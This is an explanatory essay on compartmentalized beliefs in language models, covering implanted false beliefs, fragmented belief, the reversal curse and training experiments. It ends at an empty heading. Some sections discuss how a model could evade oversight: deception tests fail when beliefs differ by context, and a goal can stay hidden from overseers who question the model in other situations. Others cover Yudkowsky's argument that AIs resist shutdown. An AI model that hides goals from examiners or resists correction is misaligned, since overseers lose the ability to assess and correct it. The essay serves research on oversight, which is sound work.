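# Compartmentalized beliefs in capable language models and what they imply for oversight

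## What it means for a language model to hold a belief in some contexts only

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it actually follows an inverse square law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

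A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Chatbots such as Claude and Gemini are language models with extra training. Researchers often want to know what a model believes, for instance whether it believes that a drug is safe or that it is being tested. That question has no single answer for the gravity model. Its belief is *compartmentalized*, meaning that it governs the model in some contexts, while a contradictory belief, or none, governs it in others. Philosophers have described people in similar terms since the 1980s, usually calling such beliefs "fragmented".

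### Weights, context and activations

A language model's output depends mostly on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The gravity model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, has about 70 billion of them. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the language and format of the request, and any role someone has assigned to it. Chance also affects the output, because a model usually picks each next piece of text at random from the likely ones.

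In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, and Slocum and colleagues used it to implant a false law of gravity in one.

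The model converts a text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives. The activations differ for every text, but the weights stay the same between conversations.

Training on a document about planets slightly changes a great many of a model's weights, and many of those weights also affect what the model says about recipes and tax law. Training doesn't add "gravity follows an inverse square law" to a stored list of beliefs. So a researcher who wants to know what a model believes has to question it, observe its behavior, or search its activations for patterns that correlate with true and false statements, and these methods can give conflicting results.

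How easily someone can retrieve information also depends on the direction of the question. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) compares an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second lets you quickly find who has a given number. The paper's human example is Jack, who can immediately tell you that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but struggles when you ask him who lives in 23-H.

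### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Language models don't contain a list of beliefs that researchers can consult, so researchers need a definition of belief that they can test from outside the model. Under the operational definition, a model believes a claim if it tends to assert the claim, reason from it and act on it, which implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

The definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to leave a knight alone because it "knows" that it would lose a rook by taking it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argued that having a belief is nothing more than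 being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett's answer to the worry that anything would then have beliefs is that attributing them must add predictive power. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already.

Whether talk of belief gives us any predictive power over language models is something one can measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. They put every case to each model with 16 different instructions, such as to state a probability, to make a decision,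 or to take or refuse a bet at given odds. Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j* they assumed

logit Pr(yes to *j* | *z*) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · logit(*z*), with β<sub>j</sub> > 0,

where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), α<sub>j</sub> sets how readily the model says yes to that instruction, and β<sub>j</sub> sets how sharply the answer turns on the belief. They then inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and predicted the others.

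One number could not predict the answers well if they had little to do with each other. For highly capable models, it put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do. It is weaker evidence that their beliefs hold everywhere, because the 16 instructions varied the question and the stakes but not the case itself. A model could do very well on this test and still believe a different law of gravity when solving physics problems.

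The definition leaves open whether a model has beliefs at all and, if it does, what the believer is. On the representational view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls the majority position among philosophers of mind, a believer must have something inside it that represents the claim and plays the right role in its thinking. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model meets this condition. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" can lead people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the term "quasi-beliefs", and argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing we talk to is tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If so, the gravity model may be more like two believers sharing a set of weights than one believer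 with a split mind.

On another view, models have no beliefs in any crisp sense, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. This may well be right, and it is compatible with the operational definition. A belief is then a set of tendencies that agree, and a compartmentalized belief is one whose tendencies agree within each context but conflict between contexts.

### Defining a compartmentalized belief

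Dennett's account has trouble with cases like the gravity model. He wrote that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional strategy gives no clear, stable answer, and there may be no fact of the matter about which beliefs they have. Elga and Rayo avoid this problem by asking what an agent believes only relative to a context. They describe an agent with an "access table", whose rows each pair a condition with the information available to the agent under it. The gravity model's table would have one row for solving problems and another for criticising texts. The table doesn't specify a mechanism, so the weights need not contain two separate modules.

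This can be made precise. Take a claim *p* and a context *c*. Within that context, give the model many questions that call for a statement about *p*, many problems whose solution depends on *p*, and many tasks in which it must do something that depends on *p*. Let *A*(*c*), *R*(*c*) and *D*(*c*) be the shares of its assertions, its reasoning and its actions that fit *p* rather than not-*p*. Choose a small tolerance ε in advance, say 0.1. The belief is compartmentalized if there are two contexts *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> such that

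*A*(*c*<sub>1</sub>), *R*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) and *D*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) are all at least 1 − ε, while *A*(*c*<sub>2</sub>), *R*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) and *D*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) are all at most ε,

and if this stays true when the researcher draws fresh samples. In a milder form, the model believes *p* in *c*<sub>1</sub> and has no settled belief either way in *c*<sub>2</sub>.

A model that reasons from the false law in one context and states in another that the law is false meets only part of this demanding standard. To test the rest, one would have the model plot an orbit while keeping the request for criticism in place.

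A context here must be a kind of situation rather than a single prompt. If every prompt counted as its own context, any stray wrong answer would count as a compartment. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to account for as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough that the table does not merely list what the agent did. Choosing those conditions takes judgement, and separation comes in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about a model's internals. They want a representation of belief to work uniformly across domains, but expect real models to fall somewhere between full uniformity and none.

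(The word has another use as well. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, mean by it that a model learns parallel internal copies of one concept, for example one for English and one for Swahili. Such copies need not contradict each other.)

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that this sort of definition does not explain behavior. The paper's example is Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. He never notices the conflict because he never brings all three beliefs to mind at once. Explaining his behavior by saying that he acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active is circular, Norby argues, because "active" only means that the belief is guiding what he does. Norby allows that we could discover the actual conditions under which each belief guides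 him, but adds that the fragments would then be superfluous. Someone supervising a model can accept that, since the conditions are what they need to know.

Norby's other objection is harder to dismiss. If believing a claim only means acting on it in some circumstances, then believing it looks the same as going along with it. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I may know that the tooth isn't gold but talk as though it were, to keep the conversation moving. A model can also go along with a claim it doesn't believe, and this is one of several ways it can seem to have a compartmentalized belief without having one.

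### Telling it apart from its look-alikes

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to rule out. A model that knows nothing about a claim may get it right in one context and wrong in another by luck. An evaluator can ask the model to choose between *p* and not-*p* in each context, then reword the question and swap the order of the options. An ignorant model's answers will change with the wording and order, whereas a model with a compartmentalized belief will keep choosing *p* in one context and not-*p* in the other.

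Repeated sampling can distinguish compartmentalization from random inconsistency. If a model answers *p* half of the time in every context, single answers from two contexts will contradict each other half of the time, which can be mistaken for compartmentalization. Twenty answers from each context are enough to tell the difference, because such a model has a 1 in 2<sup>40</sup> chance, or about one in a trillion, of answering *p* all twenty times in the first context and not-*p* all twenty times in the second.

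Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning also varies by chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several separate times about the same case, then drew several answers from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Twenty answers drawn from one piece of reasoning can look like a firm belief when they agree only because they share that reasoning. A test for firm belief therefore has to make the model reason afresh before each answer.

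A model can properly give different answers in different contexts. If asked whether Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, it should say "yes" in a conversation about the stories and "no" in one about the census, because the question is about a different claim in each. To check whether this explains a difference, we can state the claim in full ("in the real world, outside any story") and ask the model about it in both contexts. A sensible model will then give the same answer. A context can also contain evidence, such as a news report from after the model's training ended, and a model should change its mind on good evidence. A request to criticise an essay contains no evidence about gravity, so it gives the model no reason to change its mind on that subject.

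To check whether a model is knowingly playing a role, you can tell it to stop and see whether it drops the part. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini scenarios from an honesty test, including one in which it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. When they then told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini. But when its instructions stated that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, they found it very hard to get it to drop that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself. They are less sure how to interpret a model that would drop the act if asked, in a conversation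 where nobody asks, and this test cannot settle that question.

Lying is the hardest of the five to rule out. A liar believes one thing and asserts another, so the three shares in the definition should disagree within a single context, with the assertions fitting not-*p* while the reasoning and actions fit *p*. For example, a coding agent that tells its user a file is safe to open reveals the lie if it takes care never to open the file itself. In an ordinary chat, however, the model only talks, and as Smith and colleagues note, it is then unclear which of two contradictory statements to count as its real belief. Further questions may not help, because the model can lie in response to those too. The natural next step is to find out what the model says about *p* in another context, where it has no reason to lie, and to assume that it believes the same thing here.

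Compartmentalization undermines that assumption, and Smith and colleagues find that many tests for deception rely on it. This is also a problem for anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe to use. An examiner who gave the gravity model only physics problems would conclude that it believed the inverse cube law, while one who only had it criticise essays would conclude that it didn't. Each could repeat their own test many times and keep getting the same result. If a model pursues some goal only in certain situations, an overseer who interviews it in a different one may get honest, consistent answers and still learn nothing about the goal.

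## Whether general competence should remove an isolated false belief

If compartmentalized beliefs disappeared as models improved, overseers could worry less about them. Anyone who understands physics well should eventually notice that an inverse cube law of gravity gives the planets the wrong orbits, and one might expect a capable model to notice too. Compartmentalization would then mostly be a problem with weak models, which are also less dangerous.

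### The argument from 222 + 222 = 555

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagined training a system that had learned the general rules of arithmetic through practice to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. He wrote that this might work on problems like the ones it had practised, but that the exception would be "incredibly likely to break" on new problems far outside that range.

Yudkowsky's post lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and this passage uses arithmetic only as an analogy for corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people, including shutdown. He thinks corrigibility is hard to instil because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, even one as simple as bringing someone coffee. An AI that reasons well about how to reach its goals will therefore keep finding reasons to resist shutdown, and its designers are asking it to make an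 exception to that reasoning. Yudkowsky contrasts this with giving a system an opinion on a question that its general skill doesn't settle either way. He doesn't claim that the exception is impossible in principle, but he thinks nobody is on course to learn in time how to make it hold.

The analogy between a false sum and corrigibility is shaky. Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects wrong goals. His argument about corrigibility therefore has to rely on a different pressure, from the AI's own planning. In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, the user TurnTrout complained more broadly that many of the arguments were "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution". The question here is about false beliefs, though, so we can take the sum literally.

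One commenter argued that such a system would have trouble keeping a false belief about 222 + 222. Its designers presumably want it to learn from mistakes, so it needs a process that detects surprises and corrects their causes. Sooner or later it will encounter evidence about the sum. To preserve the false belief, the designers would have to shield it from this process, and then protect the shield from the same process. They also want the system to discover general principles, so it needs a way to check that its model of the world is consistent across levels. That check would threaten the false belief even if the system never counted out two groups of 222, because it already has 2 + 2 = 4 and can work out that two 111s make 222 and four make 444.

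The commenter then asked what purpose the false belief was meant to serve. The system might satisfy both its designers and its own checks by treating the question as a memory game. It would learn that people who ask for 222 + 222 want to hear 555, give them that answer, and use 444 in its plans. The exercise would have failed, because the designers wanted to change the plans, but they would still get the answer they trained for whenever they asked.

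### What one wrong sum disturbs

Suppose the system answers 555 for 222 + 222 but otherwise does arithmetic normally. That answer conflicts with its other answers. It gets 445 for 222 + 223, so raising one of the numbers by one lowers the total by 110. It gets 444 for 2 × 222, though doubling a number should give the same result as adding it to itself. It gets 333 for 555 − 222, which would have to be 222 if the original sum were right. And 555 is odd, but doubling a whole number always gives an even number.

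Moving one unit from one number to the other shouldn't change their sum, so 221 + 223, 220 + 224 and so on down to 0 + 444 should all equal 222 + 222. A system that believes 222 + 222 = 555 must either answer 555 for all 222 of these pairs or give up that rule. The grouping of the numbers also starts to matter, because (222 + 222) + 1 is 556 while 222 + (222 + 1) is 445.

If the system also keeps the correct answer, then 444 = 555, and subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111. Addition, subtraction and multiplication can still be consistent, as on a clock with 111 hours, where adding 111 to a number brings you back to where you started. But if the system also allows division, dividing both sides by 111 gives 0 = 1, and then every number equals every other.

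The number of wrong answers depends on where the error is. Someone who adds column by column and thinks that 2 + 2 = 5 will get 555 for 222 + 222 if they apply this in all three columns. Of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, 25,920 (810,000 − 80 × 99 × 99), or 3.2%, have a 2 above a 2 in at least one column, so the faulty rule would spoil those sums. An exception for 222 + 222 alone would spoil only one answer, but it requires a mechanism that recognizes the whole problem and stops the ordinary rule from applying. A language model may not add column by column, but its error would still either be broad and spoil many answers or be narrow and need a special mechanism.

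All of this assumes that the system has a rule. Elsewhere in the comments, the user Vaniver contrasted memorizing more of the times table, which can happen smoothly, with seeing the axioms behind arithmetic, which happens in a jump. Changing one entry in a memorized table doesn't affect the others. Much of what language models know, such as the birthdays of thousands of people, is more like a table than like axioms, and Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker for that kind of knowledge.

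### The case from fragmented belief

Philosophers who write about fragmented belief start from the observation that competent people hold contradictory beliefs and still manage. Norby's Magellan, whose beliefs about how the streets run can't all be true, is a version of a story David Lewis (1982) told about himself in *Logic for Equivocators*. Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. These beliefs conflict because the first two put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart.

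Lewis didn't believe everything that follows from a contradiction. His explanation was that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, another included his belief about the railway's direction, and both included his belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, so he could reason freely within it. He would have reached a contradiction only by combining premises from both.

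Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, described how someone with these beliefs would act. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. To get from the street to the tracks, he walks at right angles to the street. Lewis later concluded that both run roughly northeast-southwest, so the two directions he called north would have been about 90 degrees apart, but his walking directions would still have worked. A person could commute for a long time on beliefs like these without the mistake causing any trouble.

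In Egan's other example, a friend of his was watching a film at home when a thunderstorm cut the power. The friend decided to check email, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. Egan describes this friend as very cognitively sophisticated, and the friend obviously knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do next. This is good evidence that general competence doesn't guarantee consistency at any given moment, but much weaker evidence that an inconsistency can last, because flipping the switch exposed the mistake at once.

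Fragmentation may be useful as well as common. Elga and Rayo credit Egan with suggesting that creatures like us may be unable to do without it, because our senses make us believe things immediately and are sometimes wrong. Presumably, fragmentation stops one bad observation from affecting everything else we believe.

Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, adds that storing beliefs in clusters tied to familiar tasks saves an agent from searching through everything it knows each time it acts, and lets it use a simplified idea where that works better. By contrast, the philosopher Simon Evnine holds that an agent in a complicated world needs a single body of information so that it can use anything it knows that might be relevant. This is close to the intuition behind 222 + 222 = 555. Lengbeyer replies that a belief can be relevant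 to the topic without being relevant to the task. That seems right for a commuter who doesn't need to know where north is. It helps less with an agent that constantly faces new tasks, because it can't know in advance which clusters it will have to combine.

An agent with fragmented beliefs can still choose rationally every time, by the standard of the decision theory that Elga and Rayo (2021) developed in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. The theory describes one mind by a family of credence functions, which are assignments of degrees of belief, and each function goes with a particular kind of choice. The agent should pick the option with the highest expected value according to the function for the choice at hand. It doesn't have to know everything that follows from its beliefs.

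Arithmetic is an awkward case for these philosophers. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), used fragmentation to explain why people fail to believe the consequences of what they already believe. He treats a state of belief as a set of ways the world could be. But 222 + 222 = 444 is true in every way the world could be, so every fragment includes it, and no fragment could include 222 + 222 = 555. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Stalnaker therefore had to combine fragmentation with the idea that people who learn mathematics gain some other kind of information. Stalnaker takes this to be information about language, such as which sums a string of symbols correctly expresses. On that view, someone who "believes" that 222 + 222 = 555 has a false belief about words. The commenter's imaginary system is similar, in that it has ordinary arithmetic and an odd rule about what to say.

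Schwarz also objects that a bad chess player can consider both the rules and the position of every piece, and still choose the worse move. The fragment in which the player makes the decision contains all the necessary information, but the player hasn't worked out what follows from it. This is a problem for fragmentation as a complete theory. It should also worry anyone who expects competence to remove false beliefs, because a person can use two beliefs together without noticing that they conflict. Stronger players see more of the consequences, so ability ought to help, but only with the positions they actually think about.

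### What training penalises

Whether any of this carries over to language models depends on what their training corrects. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The total penalty is the sum of these terms, and each term involves only one context, so none compares the model's predictions across contexts.

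Suppose that half of the texts about gravity are physics textbooks, in which gravity weakens with the "square" of distance, and the other half are a recognizable set of documents in which it weakens with the "cube". A model that gives the right word 99% probability in each kind of text has a loss of about 0.01 per prediction. A model that has to make the same prediction in both can do no better than to give each word 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. So when the context reveals which word to expect, a model that contradicts itself across the two kinds of text has a lower prediction error.

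Training on text penalizes a contradiction when both beliefs affect the same prediction. For example, a text might say that two coaches bring 222 visitors each and that the organizer pays $10 per visitor. The total is $4,440, but a model that uses 555 as the sum of 222 and 222 will predict $5,550. Developers also train models by reward, having them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success. In this training too, a false belief matters only if it makes a result worse.

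Training on one fact can indirectly affect a model's answers about neighbouring facts, because the same weights often serve many problems. For example, training on 221 + 223 = 444 may make the model more likely to answer 444 for 222 + 222, even if that sum never appears in training. The strength of this effect depends on how much of the network the problems share. Howe and Wingate found that models can learn parallel copies of one concept, so even closely related problems may not share everything.

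Suppose that the developers keep rewarding 555 for the exact question while also training the model on ordinary arithmetic. An error in the column rule would make thousands of other answers wrong, while a narrow exception would affect none of them, so training pushes the model towards the exception. Better arithmetic would then confine the false answer to that one question rather than remove it, which is how a compartment could form in a very competent model. Yudkowsky's prediction is consistent with this, since he grants that the training might work on familiar problems.

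The commenter's two safeguards therefore look weaker. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so evidence presented in one conversation can correct its answers there but not in others. A model can also reason about whether its beliefs are consistent, and better models do this better, but only for beliefs that come up. Lewis's beliefs changed permanently when he noticed the conflict about Nassau Street, whereas a model today that notices a conflict loses the correction when the conversation ends, unless its developers train it on what it found or give it a memory.

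### Three predictions

If this account is right, falsehoods that conflict with a lot of a model's other knowledge should be fragile. To test this, a researcher could implant several false claims in a model and count how many things the model knows that would show each one to be false. The researcher would then train the model further on ordinary text that never mentions the claims, or have it reason at length about related problems, and see which claims survive. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible falsehoods take hold more deeply than absurd ones, but a plausible claim can still conflict with a great deal of what the model knows. People also tend to write more often about well-connected facts, so the comparison needs true facts that appeared about equally often in the original training data. Otherwise, the researcher may only be measuring the effect of repetition.

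A false belief with few connections to a model's other beliefs should be stable, even if the model is very capable. If a model has learned the wrong birthday for an obscure composer, hardly anything else it knows will contradict the date, so better reasoning is unlikely to expose the error. Yudkowsky's distinction between matters on which a system's general skill is neutral and those on which it isn't suggests the same thing. One could test this by implanting equally isolated falsehoods in models of increasing ability and giving them all the same further training. If the stronger models dropped the falsehoods without seeing evidence against them, something other than prediction error would have to be pushing them towards the truth, and the case for relying on general competence would be much stronger than it looks here.

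A model may also keep stating a falsehood that no longer affects what it does. If a model says that 222 + 222 = 555 but reasons and acts as if the sum were 444, then by the operational definition it has a habit of saying 555 but doesn't believe it. A tester can check for this by asking for the sum directly and then, in a separate conversation, giving the model a job that depends on it, such as ordering lunch for two groups of 222 visitors. If the model orders 555 lunches, the falsehood still affects its actions. Models that write out their reasoning may write "222 + 222" themselves and trigger the trained answer, so some versions of the job should need the same total without that sum, such as ordering lunch for 222 couples.

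## How training separates what a model knows by context

Pretraining scores each prediction on its own, so a model can learn the same thing several times, once for each kind of text in which it appears. Howe and Wingate tested how much models do this when separate copies bring no benefit. They trained models on several artificial "languages" that were all English and differed only in the number assigned to each word.

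### One language under eight numberings

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. The embeddings are random at the start of training, so they carry no information about which tokens mean the same thing.

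Howe and Wingate took a vocabulary of *V* = 16,384 tokens and copied it *c* times. They split their training text evenly between *c* compartments, numbered from 0 to *c* − 1, and added *jV* to every token number in compartment *j*. If "apple" is token 500, it stays 500 in compartment 0 but becomes 16,884 in compartment 1 and 33,268 in compartment 2. All the text came from the same collection of web pages, so the compartments are statistically identical, and "pie" is as likely to follow "apple" in one as in another. A model would have to learn English *c* times unless it learned the numbering rule, which would let it treat all the compartments as one language.

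To measure the cost, let *T<sub>c</sub>*(*L*) be the number of training steps that a model with *c* compartments needs to bring its loss on unseen text down to *L*. The slowdown is

*S<sub>c</sub>*(*L*) = *T<sub>c</sub>*(*L*) / *T*<sub>1</sub>(*L*).

The paper's worked example uses a model with 41.9 million weights and a loss of 4.5, which means giving the right token a probability of about 1.1%. With eight compartments, the model took 5.0 times as many steps to reach that loss as the ordinary model did (for example, 50,000 instead of 10,000), even though its larger vocabulary gave it more weights in total (159 million). A model learning eight completely separate copies of English should take about eight times as long, because each copy learns from only an eighth of the text, so this model was probably sharing something between compartments, but not much.

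More training didn't close the gap. Howe and Wingate trained their models on about 131 billion tokens, at least six times the amount a standard rule of thumb gives for models of these sizes. The final loss still rose with the number of compartments at all six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion weights. In a model with 14.7 million weights, two compartments added 0.154 to the final loss and four added 0.310. These increases lower the typical probability of the right token by about 14% and 27%, respectively.

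They attribute this to the copies competing for the network's limited capacity. The model learned English as efficiently with a second compartment of random tokens as with no second compartment, but less efficiently when that compartment contained Russian. Capacity apparently goes to any data with structure worth learning, including a second copy of English.

### Learning to translate without merging

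These networks can share knowledge between compartments. When Howe and Wingate gave words such as "apple" the same initial embedding in every compartment and let the copies drift apart freely, the model learned as efficiently as one with a single compartment. They also took a fully trained one-compartment model and duplicated its vocabulary two, four or eight times, and it returned to its old loss with 2% more training. So some weight settings work for all the compartments at once, and training stays near them if it starts there. Training from a random start did not reach them in a million steps.

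They then added translations to the training data. Some passages appeared twice in a row, in two different compartments, with a marker to show that this was a translation. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, with a final loss of about 0.002 on the second copy, or 99.8% probability for the right token. But for most numbers of compartments, this didn't improve their ordinary predictions, and it sometimes made them slightly worse. The models could translate any passage into another compartment, but they still predicted that compartment's text as if they had learned it from scratch.

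In the model with about 1 billion weights, eight compartments raised the loss by 0.35 to 0.44 as long as translations made up a quarter of the data or less. Once translations made up half, the extra loss dropped abruptly to between 0.19 and 0.24. With two compartments, adding translations to the same model's data increased the extra loss from 0.15 to 0.24.

Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. When translations made up three quarters of the data, strong weight decay let a model with six compartments benefit too, but not one with five. Howe and Wingate also tried contrastive alignment, an extra training goal that rewards the model for having similar activations when it reads the same text in two compartments, and different activations for different texts. This removed over 80% of the extra loss with six or eight compartments, 26% with four and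 none with two. With 512 texts to tell apart at each step instead of 32, it removed about 43% with two. They have no firm explanation for why merging gets easier with more copies. Perhaps a model with eight copies benefits more from merging.

Real text is less extreme, since English and Swahili documents share names, numerals and some words. Howe and Wingate trained small models on English and Chinese Wikipedia, and early in training these models did little better than models with a separate vocabulary for each language. Their larger bilingual models had too little training to show whether this lasts.

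Surprisingly, learning the same facts in a second format can make a model worse at completing them in the first. In one experiment, researchers invented 15,000 people and wrote up their details both as short biographies and as questions with answers. A small model trained only on the biographies could later complete 83.8% of the facts in them. When it also had to learn the questions and answers, this fell to 51.5% with a separate vocabulary for each format and to 18.8% with a shared one, while its accuracy on the questions was close to 100% in both cases. In this model, the two formats competed for the same weights.

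The models were all small and processed 64 tokens at a time in the main experiments, and Howe and Wingate ran most conditions only once. They also measured impaired learning rather than contradictory beliefs, since every compartment described the same world. Their experiments do establish that training can leave duplicate knowledge unmerged for a very long time, even in a model that can translate between the duplicates.

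### The reversal curse

Training can also separate the two directions of a single fact within one language. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". This is Elga and Rayo's phone book problem, except that the model has apparently never compiled the equivalent of a listing by number.

"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", rewording each one 30 times but always keeping the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest version could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could supply the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description 50.0% of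 the time, but could never name the person from the description. In that reverse direction, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the same data.

A test with questions about famous people gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it was right only 33% of the time. But the models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt, so they weren't failing at logic.

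("A is B" is only shorthand. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a fair test needs a properly inverted relation, such as "mother of" and "son of", and swapping the two names doesn't always produce one.)

Models probably fail to recall facts in reverse because of the order in which they predict text. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, supports this explanation. Its models had learned inverse relations, and training them on both orders made them almost equally accurate in both directions.

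Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what changes inside a model when the reversal curse goes away. They used training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in, so that it sometimes has to produce "Daphne Barrington" from the rest. On invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 86.4% in one type of model and 45.0% in another. When they never hid the first name, accuracy went back to 0%. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were also far apart, and the researchers found no linear transformation from one to the other. They concluded that the model learns the reverse as a separate entry, though they didn't test for nonlinear links between the two.

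Changing the training data can reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that carry no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", to the training data of a model with 1 billion weights. Without seeing any reversed facts, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. The method is fragile, though. It worked nearly every time when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% of the time when names were three tokens long. The model was also prone to a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

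In more capable models the curse is much milder, at least for facts from pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original setting, it answered 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2, and reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because a fact on Wikipedia may well appear in both orders in the training data. For new facts that appear in only one order, the old result still holds in smaller models. Coda-Forno and colleagues got close to 0% on reversed questions with ordinary fine-tuning of the version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights.

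### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model that can reverse a sentence in its prompt, but not one from its training, uses facts from the two sources differently. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) measured this difference with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about what follows from them. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt, but much worse when they had been fine-tuned on the news and had to answer without it in the prompt.

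*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also found that models generally use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they learn it through fine-tuning. It reports exceptions, including cases where models fine-tuned on "A is B" could infer "B is A" because the facts were part of a larger structure of knowledge.

Park and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning the model on questions and answers it had written about the news. The model had the news in its prompt when it wrote them, but not during fine-tuning. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then performed nearly as well as they did with the news in their prompts.

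But the gain almost disappeared if each training conversation stated the news before the question and answer. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing and found it at every model size. They attribute it to the model being able to work out the answer from the news just above it, which leaves little to learn. This fits how the loss works, since training pushes up the score of the right token in proportion to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives "28" a probability of 1% without the definition and 99% with it, including the definition reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.01, a factor of 99.

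This could matter well beyond invented news, because textbooks routinely state a definition and then use it. A model may get a lot of practice applying definitions that are on the page but very little recalling them from memory.

### What has to match for recall to work

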